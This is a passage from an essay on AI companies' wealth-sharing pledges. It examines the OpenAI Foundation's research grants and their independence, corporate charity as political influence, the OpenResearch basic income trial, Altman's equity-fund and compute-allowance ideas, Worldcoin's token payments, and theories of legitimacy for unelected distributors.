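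A donor of that size could reduce pluralism while adding money. Suppose 20 foundations each give $10 million a year to research on the risks of AI, and a new one gives $800 million. The field now has five times as much money, but one organization decides how to spend 80% of it. Researchers who want a career will study the questions it finds interesting. The other 20 foundations can still support dissenters, so the pluralism defense partly holds, but it applies much better to them than to the new one.

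The discovery defense has a different problem. Reich says that successful experiments will need government support because even the richest philanthropist can't pay for a program for everyone forever. He is right about very large programs, such as a dividend of $1,000 a year for every American. But $22 billion a year could pay 1.1 million laid-off workers $20,000 each without any legislature's approval, and the donor would then be running a program rather than testing one for the government to adopt.

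The size of a gift matters less when others can challenge what it funds. A huge donor could pay for a cancer trial whose results other scientists can check, or for a pilot program that ends unless a state adopts it. The OpenAI Foundation would find it harder to support open debate about AI, because a researcher who suspected that ChatGPT was harming people would be asking for money from the organization that controls the company that makes it.

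## Do sharing pledges buy the companies public consent?

The OpenAI Foundation's money may influence not only the researchers who apply for it but also voters, employees and officials, who may think better of a company that shares its wealth. The people who design sharing pledges have said openly that this goodwill is one reason to make them.

### Giving as a form of investing

In *Philanthrocapitalism* (2008), the journalist Matthew Bishop and the former aid official Michael Green argued that rich entrepreneurs would do more good if they gave money the way they invested it, by measuring results, putting more into what worked and dropping what didn't. Like Reich, they thought donors could take risks that politicians and companies avoid. They also warned that rich people who ignored social problems might provoke a backlash against the system that had made them rich.

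Bill Gates made a related argument at Davos that year. He said that when a company couldn't make a profit from serving poor people, it could still earn recognition, which would appeal to customers and attract good employees.

In *Winners Take All* (2018), the writer Anand Giridharadas argued that rich donors prefer solutions that require no sacrifice from them, and that they like being told to do more good but not to do less harm. For example, a company could pay to retrain the workers it had replaced while lobbying against a tax that would have helped them more. In *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), the sociologist Linsey McGoey pointed out that Carnegie and Rockefeller had also run their charities like businesses. She criticized the Gates Foundation for giving money to profitable companies, including $11 million to Mastercard for a laboratory in Nairobi.

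The Mastercard grant might still have been worthwhile if it reached people no bank would serve. Measuring results is also an advantage, as Gates's failed trial of teacher evaluation showed. But donors choose what to measure, and it would be very hard to measure whether a retraining program had made a tax less likely.

### A licence that nobody issues

Mining companies use the term "social licence" for the informal public acceptance that lets a company operate without serious political resistance. People usually credit the term to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in 1997. The year before, waste from a mine that Placer Dome partly owned had choked a river in the Philippines. Companies were learning that a government permit wasn't always enough. In 2011, protesters in Peru stopped work on Conga, a $4.8 billion gold mine,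 although the government had approved its environmental plans.

Mining companies try to win acceptance by hiring local people and paying for clinics and water supplies. The villagers have some bargaining power because they can block the road and the company can't move the ore. Towns can bargain similarly with AI companies over data centers. Fortune (2026) noted that the OpenAI Foundation announced its giving plans while communities around the country worried that data centers would raise their electricity costs. But a person who loses a job to software running a thousand miles away has no similar bargaining power.

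Suppose a company offers a town a $5 million clinic, and nobody protests against its data center. The residents may like the deal, think protest is hopeless, or not know what will happen to their bills. The company gets its social licence in all three cases. But the residents have authorized the data center only if they or their elected council voted for it and were free to refuse.

The mining industry has a standard that comes closer to public consent. Under the United Nations declaration on Indigenous peoples (2007), governments should seek those peoples' "free, prior and informed consent" before approving projects on their land. A company that announces a sharing pledge has not asked anyone whether the money is a fair price for the risks of AI.

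### What a company gets for signing

O'Keefe and colleagues tell firms that a windfall clause could improve their relations with customers, employees, citizens and governments. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than those at companies with a poor one. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a pledge would let an AI company cut pay by anything close to that amount.

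The political benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues describe are more troubling. Signing could reduce "harmful public antagonism for a small (expected) cost", and governments might be less likely to tax a signatory excessively or seize its property. People who expected to gain from the company's success might also press their government not to interfere with it. If the woman in Ohio received $1,000 a year from a company's profits, she would have a reason to oppose a tax on those profits, even if the tax would pay for something she needed more. Jay Hammond hoped that Alaskans would defend their oil fund for the same reason, but that fund belonged to the public.

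O'Keefe and colleagues needed a business case to show that directors could lawfully sign a sharing pledge, and the only taxes they write about are excessive ones. But a company and a legislature will probably disagree about which taxes are excessive.

AI leaders have made similar calculations. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that billionaires had a pragmatic reason to support a well-designed tax, because a mob would otherwise design a bad one. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that the leaders proposing ways to share wealth know the politics of extreme wealth could quickly turn dangerous. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake was reportedly meant to win the Trump administration's support, according to UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

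### Does the motive matter?

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. He thought the shopkeeper deserved no moral credit for this, but the customers still paid a fair price. Likewise, a malaria patient has little reason to care why a founder paid for her treatment, and a creditor has little reason to care why a debtor pays.

The motive matters more to someone who wants to know whether the payments will continue. A young AI company needs engineers, customers, investors and friendly officials, so it has good reasons to seem generous. If it came to earn 2% of world output and machines did most of its work, it would need much less from other people, just when it would owe the most under a windfall clause. Self-interest therefore gives a company good reason to sign a binding contract early, but can't be relied on to keep it paying without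 one.

O'Keefe and colleagues think signing the clause would be a convincing, costly signal at a time when critics dismiss many companies' ethical principles as "ethics washing". This is in some tension with their legal argument that the clause has a low expected cost, since a cheap promise is a weak signal. Signing would be a stronger signal from a company that expected its profits to be large enough to trigger payment.

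People may also give a company less credit for generosity that looks calculated. The economists Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier ran an experiment with an Italian firm that offered charitable donations to motivate workers. Workers put in less effort when the firm was plainly using the donations to increase its profits than when it wasn't.

A pollster could test whether sharing pledges improve public opinion of a company by telling half the respondents about a pledge and comparing their opinion of the company with the other half's. A favorable result would be evidence of public acceptance, but not of consent.

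### Grants that follow politicians

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi studied grants from the foundations of large American companies in three ways and found good evidence that companies use charity to influence politicians.

They found that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, as when a bank's local representative joined the committee on financial services, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When members left Congress, grants to their districts fell for a time. They also used politicians' financial disclosures to identify charities with a politician on the board. These charities were more than four times as likely to receive a grant from a given corporate foundation, even after allowing for differences such as their size.

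Need is an unlikely explanation for the first result, because a district doesn't need more charity when its representative changes committees. The grants also followed the same pattern as the companies' campaign donations. Bertrand and her co-authors estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be 2.5 times what companies gave through political action committees, which fund election campaigns, and 35% of what they spent on federal lobbying. Taxpayers subsidize the charitable giving, and voters are much less likely to notice it than campaign donations or lobbying.

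By this estimate, almost 94% of corporate giving has other explanations. The economists measured only where the money went, so they could not tell whether it changed any politician's vote.

The same four economists and Brad Hackinen came closer to measuring the effects in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), which examined public comments on proposed federal rules. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' were. When grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to the company's comments.

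Some of this may be innocent. Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, and a grant may give a small nonprofit the time to write. But an official who receives similar letters from a company and a charity may take them for independent opinions, unaware that the company has funded the charity.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million program

Governments have only begun to consider how to tax AI profits, and the OpenAI Foundation already plans to pay for research on the subject. Reuters reported on May 27, 2026, that the Foundation would commit an initial $250 million to work on AI's economic effects. That is about six times what it gave away in 2025.

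Siddarth and Zaremba write in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the first of the program's three parts is measurement, including whether the gains from AI go to workers, customers, governments or owners. The second is help for people whose work is disrupted, such as insurance against lower wages and easier access to unemployment benefits. Siddarth and Zaremba note that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed.

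The third part concerns a future in which wages make up much less of people's income. The Foundation would support research and trials on moving taxes from labor to capital, collecting part of companies' windfall profits, and setting up public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska. Tax rates or dividends could change automatically, for instance when workers' share of national income fell.

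The OpenAI Foundation will spend some of the money on outside organizations and some on its own staff. Its job advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, offers $300,000 to $600,000 a year to someone who will choose which research to fund and end projects that aren't working. Candidates must take transformative AI seriously, which may rule out economists who think its effects will be modest. But the advertisement also suggests hiring an expert on gradual disempowerment, so the Foundation isn't looking only for optimists.

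Siddarth and Zaremba promised to announce the first projects before the end of 2026. The ten latest headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page, which ran to October, mentioned no grants from the program, though the Foundation may have made some without publicizing them.

### How free are the grantees?

Siddarth and Zaremba want to strengthen an "independent, well-resourced ecosystem" of researchers. They don't say in their announcement whether grantees may publish without the OpenAI Foundation's approval, or whether anyone outside the Foundation will help choose them. The Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently of OpenAI, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Zaremba is a co-founder of OpenAI.

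OpenAI's other schemes differ a good deal in how much freedom they give grantees. Its Economic Research Exchange offers outside economists $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use OpenAI's products (OpenAI, 2026). They control the design and analysis of their studies, but they have to sign a confidentiality agreement, share interim findings, and publish through an OpenAI review meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Protecting users' privacy is a good reason for a review, but "appropriate context" is vague enough that OpenAI could invoke it when it disagrees with the economists about what the results mean.

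The company accepted stronger guarantees in November, when it gave $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. The Foundation could adopt the same terms for its economic program.

The Foundation has given other grantees a lot of freedom. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all such charities. PICO belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, and planned to stay in it. But during its court fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, another coalition member. The company asked for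 internal communications and looked for links to Musk. Some of the nonprofits saw this as intimidation.

Researchers may also come to depend on a company's products. OpenAI awarded a team in Singapore $100,000, half of it in credits for OpenAI's models, to build an AI tool that predicts how households would respond to policies such as cash handouts (Koh, 2026, *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*). Anthropic's 2025 grants for economists also combined cash and credits (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

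### Paying for research on one's own taxes

Bracy, who leads the nonprofit TechEquity, doubts that the Foundation can act independently on anything that matters to OpenAI. "They're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company," she said in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026). She said this two months before the economic program began, but taxes are an obvious test of her claim.

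The Foundation's shares would give it a conflict of interest even if none of its directors had ties to the company. If a new tax reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's $167 billion holding would lose $16.7 billion, about 67 times the program's initial budget. The Foundation grows richer when the company succeeds, which is a serious problem for research on how to tax the company, though Taylor has presented it as an advantage.

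Defenders can reply that the program includes the taxes that could cost the Foundation most, and that it could have kept to job training if it had only wanted to protect its shares. This is a good point, but OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns in April, so the Foundation is paying to study ideas that the company had accepted in principle. The Foundation would be more convincing if it funded an economist who wanted a much higher tax than OpenAI did.

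Stephen Kinsella, an economist at the University of Limerick, worries more broadly that AI companies and their foundations can change what economists study without censoring anyone. If they offer money, prestige and interesting work, economists will move towards questions about AI and away from subjects such as climate and health. Kinsella thinks the neglected questions may eventually inspire a revolt, but he asks who will pay for it. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) summarizes his argument.

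Companies are also hiring economists directly. Google and Anthropic have recruited three leading professors who study AI and jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, and want research that officials and business leaders will read. Some evidence suggests that economists' employers affect their findings. A 2021 comparison of 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy, found that central banks' own researchers reported larger benefits than academics did. The central bank researchers may have known more about the policy, but those who reported larger effects also tended to have better careers.

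Independent economists may still prefer OpenAI's money to no money, especially if they need data that only the company has. The Foundation could make their work more credible by letting an outside panel choose the grants and by guaranteeing their right to publish. California went further in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The foundations that received the insurers' charitable assets, such as the California Endowment, were governed separately from the insurers.

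Governments could also pay for more of the research themselves. A one-time 1% levy on a company worth $850 billion would raise $8.5 billion, or 34 times the initial budget of the Foundation's program.

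## What have developer-funded basic income trials shown, and would free computing power be different?

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, were paying for economic research years before the Foundation announced its program. In a 2016 blog post, Altman called for giving people "enough money to live on", according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). He then started a trial to see what people would do with regular cash. He now prefers giving people a share of AI itself, possibly as computing power they could use or sell.

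### The OpenResearch study

From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. A lottery decided who got the larger payment, so later differences between the groups should mostly come from the extra money. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman backed, organized the study with economists from several universities.

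The payments totaled $39.6 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* lists $14 million from Altman, $15 million from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. OpenAI also funded OpenResearch, according to Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It*. The University of Toronto, where one of the economists works, reports that two federal agencies helped fund the research.

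The participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised them by 40%. The payments were legally gifts. The nonprofits left out people who received federal disability benefits or lived in public housing, because the extra money might have made them ineligible for that help.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied the effects on work. The same team examined health in *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) and household finances in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024).

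| Outcome | Effect of getting $1,000 a month instead of $50 |
|---|---|
| Having a job | 4.1 percentage points less likely |
| Working time | 1 to 2 hours a week less, and about the same for partners |
| Own income, leaving out the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Household spending | At least $300 a month higher |
| Stress and food security | Better in the first year, then no different |
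| Physical health | No improvement |
| Net worth (savings and property minus debts) | Almost no change |

The fall in earnings was moderate, at about 28 cents for every extra dollar households received. The extra payments were $11,400 a year, so a typical household earned about $3,200 less but was still about $8,200 better off. The size of the effect on employment is less certain, because the estimated drop was 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 in employers' records. The 4.1 in the table combines the two.

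People used most of the freed time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change in job quality, new businesses or degrees earned. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and went to hospital more often, but they were no healthier. They were about 30 on average, so three years may have been too short for health benefits to appear. They also had slightly more assets than the control group, but more debt too.

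Many journalists took the results as a defeat for basic income. The head of UpTogether, a nonprofit that gives poor families cash, complained in Fortune (2024) that journalists had misread the study. Landry (2024), who reviewed guaranteed income trials for the Jain Family Institute, thought the results should disappoint the keenest supporters and opponents alike. Vivalt and colleagues concluded that the main benefit was choice, since recipients could use the money for whatever mattered most to them. They also estimated that such a program would give recipients roughly a dollar of benefit for every dollar it cost the government.

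OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes recipients whose experiences differed in ways the averages don't show. A woman it calls Lisa took a job that paid too little to cover her expenses, used the cash to make up the difference, and was earning close to six figures two years later. Tessa had a brain injury, and the government had repeatedly refused her disability benefits. She quit a warehouse job that was making her health worse and lived on the cash. It was unclear how she would manage when the payments stopped.

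These results were probably disappointing to a funder who had championed basic income. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and they published the findings even though two of the six worked for OpenResearch. This is a good precedent for the OpenAI Foundation's economic program, but not a very demanding one, because evidence about how poor people spend $1,000 doesn't threaten the value of OpenAI's shares.

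### Three years compared with a lifetime

People may behave differently if they expect the money to last. *On the UBI Paper* quotes the philanthropist John Arnold, who suspects that a trial would need to last at least five years, and perhaps much longer, to reveal how behavior changes. Someone who will need a job again in two years, when the payments end, has a good reason not to quit now. In the OpenResearch study, recipients looked for work more actively in the final year, and the employment gap between them and the control group seemed to narrow near the end. A lifetime payment of the same size might therefore reduce work more than the trial did.

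But a lasting promise can also encourage people to invest. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared Kenyan villages where people expected monthly payments for 12 years with villages where they would end after two. After two years, both groups had received about the same amount, but the short-term payments had noticeably smaller economic effects. People with the 12-year promise started more businesses and did not work less overall, though many moved from wage work to self-employment. A third group got the money as a lump sum and did at least as well, so having enough cash at once may matter as much as the promise.

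Rural Kenya is very different from Dallas or Chicago, and most American trials have been short. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American trials between 2017 and 2025. On average, the 30 randomized trials that reported on employment raised it by 0.8 percentage points, but the four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight because many of the others were very small and lost touch with many participants. Even the best trials took place during or soon after the pandemic.

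These trials can't test what would happen if everyone received the money. Paying 250 million American adults $12,000 each would cost $3 trillion a year, and the taxes to fund it would also affect people's work. Landlords might raise rents. Employers might have to offer better terms, which is the main effect republican supporters of a basic income hope for. A trial with 1,000 recipients spread over 19 counties would put little pressure on employers to do so.

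A privately funded trial also reveals little about having a right to the money, because no participant has one. When the payments ended, Tessa had nobody to appeal to. The control group was just as poor as the recipients but got a twentieth as much. That is acceptable in an experiment, which needs a comparison, but a law that gave $1,000 a month to one poor person in three by lottery would be hard to defend.

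While the trial lasted, the nonprofits kept paying people who refused to answer the researchers' questions, so recipients didn't have to please the payer to keep getting the money. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found that the money did little to change who made the decisions at home.

Some answers about lasting effects should come soon. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their plans, listed the trial as completed in July. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, plan to follow the participants up to March 2026, more than two years after the last payment. OpenResearch has also begun RISE, a study of rural communities that again uses cash, and is exploring whether access to AI tools can reduce inequality, according to *What would happen if we asked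 bigger questions?*

### Altman's American Equity Fund

Altman's most detailed plan for sharing wealth relied on taxes rather than voluntary giving. "Moore's Law for Everything" (Altman, 2021) proposed that the US government create an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in new shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal payment, partly in cash and partly in shares.

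Altman projected about $13,500 per adult after ten years. He assumed that the value of American companies ($50 trillion) and land ($30 trillion) would double to a combined $160 trillion, and expected the tax itself to reduce that by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% levy would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. About $8,500 of that would come from the levy on companies, paid in shares, so a person with no other income might have to sell many of them to pay the rent.

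The 15% looks too low. Suppose investors will pay $100 for a share that returns $4 a year, rising with the economy. If the government starts taking 2.5% of the share's value every year, investors who still want a 4% return will pay only about $62, because $4 is roughly 6.5% of $62, enough to cover both the tax and their return. If companies and land both lost 38% of their value, the yearly payment would be about $9,900, which is still large, and Altman thought AI might make the economy grow much faster than he had assumed.

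This was a proposal for a tax that would have applied to OpenAI and its competitors. Altman wanted the full rates to apply only once the economy had grown by half. He would also have banned people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, to stop them from giving up a lifetime's income for a single purchase, such as a car. A constitutional amendment would have limited the tax rates, partly to stop citizens from repeatedly voting themselves more money.

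He justified the two levies differently. He argued that landowners should share the value of land because the people and businesses around it create much of that value. This is close to Thomas Paine's claim that landowners owe the public something. He defended the levy on companies mainly on the basis of incentives, arguing that people who own shares in the economy will want it to grow.

Altman's later ideas have been much less definite. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether the future might need "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. By July 2025 he was talking about "universal basic wealth" (TBPN Digest, *Sam Altman on Theo Von*, 2025). In an April 2026 interview, he said a fixed payment could be useful but would not be enough (Asia Business Daily, *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*). He now favors collective ownership "in compute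 or in equities or something else" (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). Earlier in April, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

Weeks worries that private versions of these plans would replace citizenship with dependence on a company. Shares in a broad public fund would carry much less of that risk than computing power provided by a single developer.

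### What would the holder of free compute own?

Compute is the processing power that runs AI models. In Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, Altman is quoted suggesting that everybody get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he never explained the idea further. A slice could mean a yearly allowance, a percentage of a company's total computing capacity, or ownership of particular chips, and these would be worth very different amounts.

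One way to give people free computing power is through an allowance. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose the woman in Ohio, who no longer has a job, gets 10 billion tokens a year when a million tokens cost $2. She can't pay for food or rent with tokens, so she sells them for up to $20,000. She couldn't charge more than $2 per million, because buyers could go to the developer instead. The developer therefore effectively sets her income. If it halved its price every year, her allowance would be worth $2,500 after three years.

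Altman wants prices to fall. He has said that OpenAI aims to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. That would be good for people who use AI, but disastrous for anyone who has to live by reselling it. Altman could answer that cheap AI would make everything else cheap too, as he argued in a 2021 essay. But he also predicted in that essay that land would become more valuable, so the woman in Ohio might still struggle to pay her rent.

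Altman suggested giving everyone in the world a trillion tokens, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. At $2 per million tokens, each person's share would be worth $2 million. But the price would collapse if billions of people tried to sell theirs at once, so the number of tokens matters less than it may seem.

A percentage of total capacity would hold its value better. If the price of computing halved while capacity grew fourfold, a fixed percentage would be worth twice as much. This fits Altman's hope that people could own something that grows. But somebody would have to pay for electricity, buildings and new chips. If the holders paid, they would keep only what was left after costs, which is much like owning shares in the company, except that shares would be easier to sell.

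Owning particular chips would be worse for most people. Technology companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, and a chip may lose most of its resale value sooner. The woman in Ohio would own an aging machine in someone else's data center and need money to replace it. A right to run a particular model has a similar weakness. Developers retire old models, and a slice of GPT-7 might be worth little once GPT-9 came out.

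The developer could also reduce the value of an allowance by changing its terms. Unless a contract or statute forbade it, the company might ban resale, let unused tokens expire, or suspend people for breaking its acceptable-use rules. People who used their compute would leave a record of what they used it for, whereas someone given cash can spend it on a lawyer without telling the giver. According to TBPN Digest, Altman has warned that courts can order OpenAI to hand over people's conversations with ChatGPT.

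| | Cash | Yearly allowance of tokens | Percentage of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Anything for sale | AI services, or whatever the resale money will buy | The same |
| **Value over time** | Falls with inflation unless the payment rises | Falls as AI gets cheaper | Grows if total spending on computing grows |
| **Dependence on the issuer** | For future payments only | Also for the price, the rules and a working service | Also for new chips and honest measurement of capacity |

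Compute has one advantage over cash. If AI became essential and chips were scarce, companies might outbid ordinary people for compute. Someone with a fixed cash income could then lose access to AI, while someone with a compute allowance could keep using it or sell the allowance at a high price. That is a good reason to guarantee everyone some access, as governments do with schooling, but not to give people compute in place of money to live on.

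### World's tokens

World (formerly Worldcoin), a project Altman co-founded, has gone further than any of these ideas because it has distributed something. A metal ball called the Orb scans a person's iris and turns it into a code, which World uses to check that the person hasn't already signed up. At its launch in July 2023, World gave users outside the United States 25 digital coins and said they would get more as a basic income, Weiss (2023) reported. (These coins are also called tokens, but are unrelated to the tokens that measure AI use.) World had scanned the eyes of a little over two million people by the launch.

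World was trying to solve a real problem. Paying everyone on earth requires a way to avoid paying anyone twice, and hundreds of millions of people have no official identity documents. Although the woman in Nairobi can't claim an American dividend, she could have lined up for an Orb in 2023.

Her 25 coins would have given her very little to live on. They would have been worth about $296 at their peak in March 2024, but only about $6 at the $0.25 price Coinlive reported in spring 2026. A coin is worth only what someone will pay for it, and its issuer can add to the supply. According to Coinlive, the World Foundation, which oversees the project, had sold about 239 million coins for roughly $65 million. Ryan's *How Sam Altman’s Worldcoin Engineered Its Token Launch* reports that World gave 43 million coins to users at launch and lent 100 million to trading firms. Those loans may have made it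 easier for users to sell, but the users had no say in them.

Regulators have mostly objected to how World obtained consent. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to the scans, after complaints that World had told people too little, had scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw their consent. In January 2025 Brazil's authority banned World from paying people for scans, because the money could distort their decisions, especially if they were poor. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World had broken data protection law and could not rely on consent it had obtained by offering coins. The court ordered it to delete the data it had collected from Kenyans.

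World says it protects users' privacy and doesn't need to know who they are. Governments also ask for identification before they pay benefits, and some take fingerprints. An adult could reasonably agree to a scan for $50. But supporters of a basic income want it to help poor people refuse bad offers, and World required people to accept an offer before they could get any money. Victorian paupers faced a harsher version of this choice when they had to give up their vote to get relief.

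### Turning an experiment into an entitlement

The OpenResearch payments would become an entitlement if a legislature gave them the features that turned British poor relief into a right, such as fixed eligibility rules, lasting funding and a way to appeal. A researcher can reasonably end a trial because recipients' health didn't improve, but an entitlement, like an old-age pension, would have to continue despite disappointing results for as long as the law stayed in force.

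Altman's proposal for an American Equity Fund included a tax to finance it and a simple rule for who would qualify. It would still need a rule for how much to pay out. His constitutional amendment would have controlled the tax rates, but legislators could still have cut the payments, as Alaska's legislators have done with the oil dividend.

Compute would need the most additional protection. A law could let people use their allowance with any developer or exchange it for a guaranteed amount of cash that rose with the cost of living. The issuer could then no longer reduce their income by cutting its prices. But the government would in effect be promising cash, so it might as well pay cash and let people who wanted compute buy it at the price large companies pay.

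World could remove its worst condition, the required iris scan, by also paying people who prove their identity another way. Its users would also need a claim on an organization that could afford to pay them in something more stable than a cryptocurrency.

An entitlement can be small. Sidar's *Every citizen a shareholder* describes a federal program, opened in July 2026, that entitles every American child born between 2025 and 2028 to $1,000 from the government, invested in an index fund. Tessa received $36,000 from the OpenResearch study, but a child officials wrongly left out of the federal program would have a better legal claim to the $1,000 than Tessa ever had to her next payment.

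## Can private distribution be legitimate without a democratic mandate?

Congress voted for the accounts that give American children a claim to $1,000. If an AI company's foundation sent $1,000 to the woman in Nairobi, its directors would choose her, the amount and the terms without a public vote.

Companies that talk about "democratizing" AI often blur the difference between sharing profits and sharing decisions about those profits. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. A company could pay everyone on earth without asking anyone's opinion. Seger and colleagues think shared decisions should come first, because the people affected might want something different from what the company plans.

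### Four possible sources of authority

Consent is the simplest source of authority for a private foundation, since a clinic that accepts a grant agrees to its conditions. But consent means little when refusing would be ruinous, and a clinic that was turned down has not agreed to the foundation's decision.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases authority on fair procedure. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people disagree about justice and tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair, so they need to be able to see that a decision treats them as equals. An equal vote lets them see this. A foundation that chose malaria research over help for the unemployed might have weighed everyone's interests perfectly, but a laid-off worker would have to trust that it had.

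Christiano doesn't want a world election, partly because people's stakes in global decisions are so unequal. Someone who lived on an AI dividend would care about every change to it, while a banker might not notice. Christiano prefers treaties that democratic states negotiate fairly and are free to reject. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that this freedom to stay out is the proposal's real advantage over global democracy when stakes are unequal. A country too poor to turn down the dividend would benefit less from that freedom.

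In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that authority could come from serving people well. On his account, someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgment. An expert who gives a nurse dosing rules for malaria drugs meets this test, but a founder who makes the woman in Ohio take a retraining course does not, since she probably knows better what she needs. Raz also thought that in some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well.

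Raz's test applies to people who are told what to do, whereas a foundation mostly decides who gets money. The test may apply more usefully to the founder. If he has a duty to help people, and charity evaluators know better than he does how to help them, he should follow their advice instead of his own taste.

The last possible source of legitimacy is good results. A doctor's good results give a patient an excellent reason to accept treatment, but the philosopher David Estlund objects that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others. Several foundations might each have a good but quite different plan for spending $10 billion, and their expertise would not show which of them should decide.

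### A standard for institutions that nobody elects

International organizations face a similar problem, since no world electorate chooses them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard for judging whether such organizations are legitimate. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and using penalties or rewards to get people to follow them.

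Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak country may join the World Trade Organization (WTO) because staying out would do it too much harm. They also think it unrealistic to demand global democracy, because no world political community exists to support it. They think people should not insist that an institution be fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it.

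Their own standard combines five things:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution doesn't persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something valuable that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.
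- **Openness to challenge.** It justifies controversial decisions in public and gives outsiders the information to contest them, including decisions about its goals and whom it answers to.
- **Ongoing consent of democratic states** that respect their citizens' rights.

The United Nations' Oil-for-Food program is an example of a failure of integrity. It let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to buy food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government, and UN officials didn't follow their own accountability procedures.

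An institution can fall short on one of these points and still be legitimate, especially if the alternatives are bad. But Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent secrecy as evidence against an institution, just as a buyer would distrust a used-car dealer who refused to let a mechanic look at the car. They also warn that accountability to the wrong people can make things worse. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors.

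They were writing about organizations that states create, and a private gift is usually not an attempt to rule anyone. A foundation comes closer to ruling when thousands of people live on its payments and must meet its conditions. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a real democratic public, so it is reasonable to try it on a private distributor too. Consent is the hardest part to apply, because a foundation needs approval from the place where it is registered but not from most of the places its decisions affect.

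### What a cap leaves undecided

A cap on returns, such as the one OpenAI used to have, limits how much investors can take. Deciding who gets the rest requires a separate rule and somebody with the authority to make it.

In most US states, a public commission decides what return a private electricity company may aim to earn, typically just under 10% a year on shareholders' money. The commission holds hearings, consumer groups can object, and courts can review the decision. The limit lowers customers' bills. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed a limit with its first investors, who could earn up to 100 times their money, or about 26% a year over 20 years. Anything above that would have gone to the nonprofit.

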